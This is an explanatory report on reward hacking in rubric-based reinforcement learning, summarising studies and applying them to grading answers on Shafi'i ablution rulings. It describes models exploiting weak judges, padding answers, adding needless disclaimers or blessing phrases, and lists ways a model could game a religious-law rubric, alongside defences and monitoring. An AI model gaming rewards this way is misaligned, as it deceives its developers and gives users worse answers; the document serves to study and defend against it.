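Here *w*ₖ is the weight of criterion *k*, *n*ₖ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but didn't at the previous check, and *j*ₖ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. If a model newly earns credit on 40 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 10 of them, the rate is 25%.

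| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

The starting rate of 39% doesn't mean that the model was already gaming, because a weak judge makes random mistakes that show up among the newly credited criteria. Part of the rise could also happen without gaming, because mistakes make up more of a model's new credit once the model runs out of real improvements.

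But the model trained with the weak judge also got worse on HealthBench, where a different model did the grading. Its score peaked at 29.3% at step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450, while its training reward kept rising. The model trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% and stayed close to that. Models of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in exploitation as the smaller one, so the problem isn't limited to very small models.

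Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits into three kinds. The examples from the ablution question are additions.

| What the judge did | Share | How it could happen with the Shafi'i husband |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted part of a criterion as the whole | 36.0% | The key requires "broken, unless something lay between their skin", and the judge passes "broken" |
| Credited something the answer never stated | 34.6% | The answer quotes "touched women", and the judge assumes that it has given the Shafi'i reading |
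| Accepted something merely related | 29.4% | The answer names desire as the cause, and the judge passes it because desire has to do with touching |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the different kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions. A better judge therefore makes fewer mistakes of the same kinds. A developer can reduce the number further by splitting compound entries in the answer key into single claims and making the judge quote the words that satisfy each one.

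### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a bad answer if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with the medical model that had trained under the strong judge. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the original model's on 78.4%. Their average ratings, from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

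| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

The judges without the rubric were told to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one, so some of the reversal comes from asking them a different question. No physicians compared the answers, and on HealthBench questions the overall rating fell much less, from 4.64 to 4.41. Still, the fall in factual correctness isn't a matter of taste, and the September 2026 medical study found a similar split between coverage and appropriateness.

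Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics caused the problem by rewarding what an answer contains far more than they penalised its faults. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that check for errors or forbid something carried 8.6%.

| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
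|---|---|---|---|
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Good style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Verified correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Absence of a particular fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The largest gains were in disclaimers and mentions of topics, which a model can add to almost any answer. Specific statements, which require knowledge of the subject, improved much less. The rubric's imbalance is hard to avoid, because an expert can list what a good answer should contain but not every way an answer might mislead. The evidence is correlational, though, because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a model on a rebalanced rubric to see whether the decline went away.

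### Where gaming would probably move in religious law

The closest evidence on pious phrasing comes from Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They gave a judge model a known bias by adding 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as a blessing phrase.

On medical questions, Qwen3-4B began to exploit the blessing bonus at about step 68, sooner than any other bias tested. Its HealthBench score was 42.8 before training. The score rose to 47.4 when the model trained without the bonus but only to 43.2 with it, so the bonus eliminated nearly all of the improvement. On general instructions, the model never learned to exploit the same bonus.

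Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the rewarded feature already appears in good answers early in training. The more often it does, the sooner the model finds the bonus. Blessings are common in fatwas, including sound ones, so a model that trains on religious questions might find a bonus for them even faster. However, the bonus they tested was artificial and large, and smaller ones would take longer to find.

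If a rubric gives no credit for blessings, a model can't raise its score by adding them. The following table lists other ways a model might game the rubric instead. These are inferences from the medical and scientific results, since none of these studies trained a model on religious law.

| Criterion | Cheap habit | Why it might earn credit |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Attaching a familiar verse to every legal claim | A judge that accepts anything on the topic will pass it |
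| Fidelity | Listing every school's opinion on every question, with the asker's school labelled | The list includes the right ruling |
| Reasoning | Naming the effective cause without using it | A judge may assume that the ruling follows from it |
| Register and hedging | Telling every asker that the ruling depends on facts a scholar must hear | For some questions, the key calls for exactly that |

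The long list of opinions is the hardest of these to stop. A survey that includes the correct Shafi'i view gets full marks for fidelity, and the register sheet would deduct at most 0.4 points for making the ruling hard to find and running too long. A model could therefore learn to survey four schools even when the user only asks whether he needs to wash.

A model could name a cause without using it. Suppose the husband wore gloves, and an answer says that skin contact breaks ablution but then tells him to wash again. The cause is right, but the ruling doesn't follow from it, because the gloves prevented skin contact. A careful jurist would fail the answer on application, but a weak judge might fill in the missing reasoning and pass it.

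A model can gain points by adding disclaimers even if formulaic hedges earn nothing. Suppose the key requires a referral to a scholar on one question in ten, and the referral is worth a point there. A model that adds it to every answer gains an average of 0.1 points per answer without learning which questions need it. The score sheet should therefore deduct something for a referral that the key doesn't require. It should do the same for invented conditions, since a model could add "unless there was cloth between you" to rulings where cloth makes no difference.

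Gaming separate scores would probably do less harm than gaming an overall mark. With a gate on fidelity, padding earns nothing unless the ruling is right, so most of the gaming would involve correct answers. A Shafi'i who has to read four paragraphs to find the right ruling is better off than one who gets Answer A. The main exception is when the judge can't reliably tell whether the ruling is right, because padding can then raise the scores of wrong answers too.

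### Removing criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to make shortcuts less reliable by leaving a random share of the criteria out of the reward at each training step. They scored all the answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so the scores were still comparable.

They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade its answers to other sets of questions. These are the stronger model's scores:

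| | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Full rubric, best score | 31.2 | 67.5 |
| Full rubric, average over steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| Half the criteria left out, best score | 31.5 | 69.8 |
| Half the criteria left out, average over steps 400–600 | 30.1 | 57.4 |

The method made the decline smaller but didn't prevent it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. In medicine, leaving out 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than leaving out none. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated the answers did worse still, perhaps because the model was learning to game those criteria. Nearly every result comes from a single training run.

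Overlapping criteria weaken the method. If three criteria restate one requirement and each has a 50% chance of being removed, all three are removed together only 12.5% of the time (0.5³). Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria as a block, which raised the stronger model's scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

Their rubrics averaged nearly 30 criteria and always kept at least three. Under that rule, a form with four scores could lose only one, and a quarter of the time that score would be fidelity, which would remove the gate. It would make more sense to keep fidelity throughout training and remove individual lines from the other sheets, such as one of the reasoning steps. Nobody appears to have tested this.

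### Attacking the rubric before training

RubricArmor looks for loopholes before training begins. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, describe it as a cycle of attack and repair:

1. A model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect.
2. A second model confirms that the defect is real.
3. A third model revises the rubric so that the answer fails.
4. A reviewing model checks that the revision catches the defect and keeps the other valid criteria.

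The cycle runs for up to seven rounds. In one example, an answer that put Paris in Asia got full marks because the rubric covered only the name of France's capital.

The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time on average across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go and 74.0% for the best competing method. The improvement didn't depend on longer rubrics, since the average number of criteria on one group of tests rose only from 4.4 to 4.7. Writing out the bad answers was important, because asking a model to describe possible weaknesses without writing an answer raised accuracy only to 71.7%.

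Three small models trained on the repaired rubrics got the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons. They led every comparison that controlled for length or style, which suggests that they weren't winning by padding their answers. The researchers call this indirect evidence against reward hacking, but they didn't measure an exploitation rate.

For religious law, a jurist should confirm the defects, since a model that misjudges one could introduce an error into a correct key. A good first attack would be an answer that gives the right ruling and then tells the husband not to worry about it. If that answer gets full marks, the rubric needs a line penalizing advice that undermines the ruling.

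### Penalties, and rubrics that change during training

The evidence is mixed on whether adding penalties for faults helps when rubrics mostly reward answers for including required content. Gunjal and colleagues included "pitfall" criteria for common mistakes in their medical checklists, but the score was 37.2% with or without them. They suspect that the model that wrote these criteria couldn't predict which mistakes would matter.

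Penalties may work better if they are based on actual bad answers. Viswanathan and colleagues had a model write some checklists from the instruction alone and others after reading answers of varying quality. Models trained with the second kind scored higher on FollowBench, 75.3 to 72.8. Before writing penalties for a key, a jurist could read a dozen of the model's wrong answers to the question.

Penalties also need a clear statement of what an answer may and may not claim. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, wrote questions that push for a firm conclusion when the evidence doesn't allow one. One question called for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain Covid-19 outcomes, although the evidence included no prevention trials. Under a model-written rubric, an answer that asserted "0.0%" scored the full 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

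Across 150 such questions, an attacking model could exploit between 8% and 26% of the rubrics, depending on which model had written them. On 45 especially hard questions, the lowest rate was 36%. The rate fell to zero when the rubric followed a list of permitted and forbidden claims, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the same list was used to decide which answers counted as violations. The rates also depend heavily on how violations are checked. With the same rubrics, attacks and scores, different methods gave rates of 33%, 67% and 76%.

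In religious law, for example, if the answer key records that Ibn Hajar and al-Ramli disagree and the asker hasn't said where he lives, the key should list as an error any claim that the Shafi'i school has only one ruling. Otherwise an answer that confidently gives one ruling could score at least as well as one that honestly reports the disagreement.

A developer can also revise the rubric during training, since some bad habits appear only then. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this as a next step but didn't test it. Jurists could read the highest-scoring answers every hundred steps or so and add a penalty for any new habit. The developer would then have to rescore a fixed set of earlier answers with the new rubric, because otherwise a drop in reward could mean either a worse model or a stricter rubric.

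### What to watch while the model trains

The reward is a poor guide to when to stop training. With the weak judge, it peaked at or near the end, long after the panel's scores had begun to fall. The developer needs measures that the model isn't trained on.

| Measure | How to take it | What should cause concern |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out criteria | Score 100 answers on qualities that never enter the reward | They fall while the reward rises |
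| Blind jurists | Compare 100 pairs of answers without the rubric, names or scores | They prefer the earlier version |
| Answer length | Record the median for each type of question | It climbs without a reason in the question |
| Exploitation rate | Have stronger judges or jurists recheck newly credited criteria | It rises from one check to the next |

Held-out criteria could include whether the husband would know what to do before his next prayer and whether every sentence is relevant to his question. If the developer later adds one of these to the reward, it is no longer held out and needs a replacement.

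The jurists should compare the current model's answers with those of the best version so far. If they compared them with the original model's answers, they could miss a decline, since a model that improved a lot and then got somewhat worse would still win. Without a rubric, jurists may favour classical phrasing, and the matched-pair test measures how much. The model can't learn to exploit this bias, because the jurists' preferences are never used as rewards. But an ornate style could still hide a decline from them, which is one reason to use held-out criteria as well.

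Growing answer length is a warning sign, but it doesn't show on its own which model is getting worse. In medicine, answers grew to 4.1 times their original length with the weak judge and 2.8 times with the strong one. Length is also a poor target, since limiting it did not solve the problem in the September 2026 medical study.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers while it can see the criteria. The developer compares the probability the model assigns to those answers when it can and cannot see the criteria. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. With the weak judge, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

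This measure can show that the judge is giving false credit, but not that the rubric is bad. With the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until near the end of training, so a developer who relied on this measure alone would have kept training, even though the judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

An AI agent can also search the training logs for new habits. Wang and colleagues built one that was given only the questions, rubrics, answers, scores and step numbers. It detected gaming in all six test runs and placed the start of the blessing phrases at step 75, close to the reference point of 68. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. Every run contained gaming, so this test doesn't measure the agent's false alarm rate.

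The developer should write down the stopping rule before training begins. A reasonable one would save the model at steps 25, 50 and 100, then every 100 steps, and take all the measures each time. The early checks should catch a decline as sudden as the one in the medical study. Training stops if, at two checks in a row, the reward has risen and one of these is true:

- the held-out score is below its best by more than the margin of error, or
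- jurists prefer the current version in fewer than 40% of the pairs that they don't call ties.

If 80 of the 100 pairs aren't ties, a version just as good as the earlier one would fall below 40% by chance about 3% of the time. With new questions at each check, that would happen twice in a row less than once in a thousand times. At three minutes a pair, each check takes a jurist five hours.

After stopping training, the developer returns to the best saved version and has a jurist read the 50 highest-scoring answers from the last version. If most of those answers survey four schools when the questioner named one, for example, the developer adds a penalty for unrequested surveys to the rubric before resuming training.
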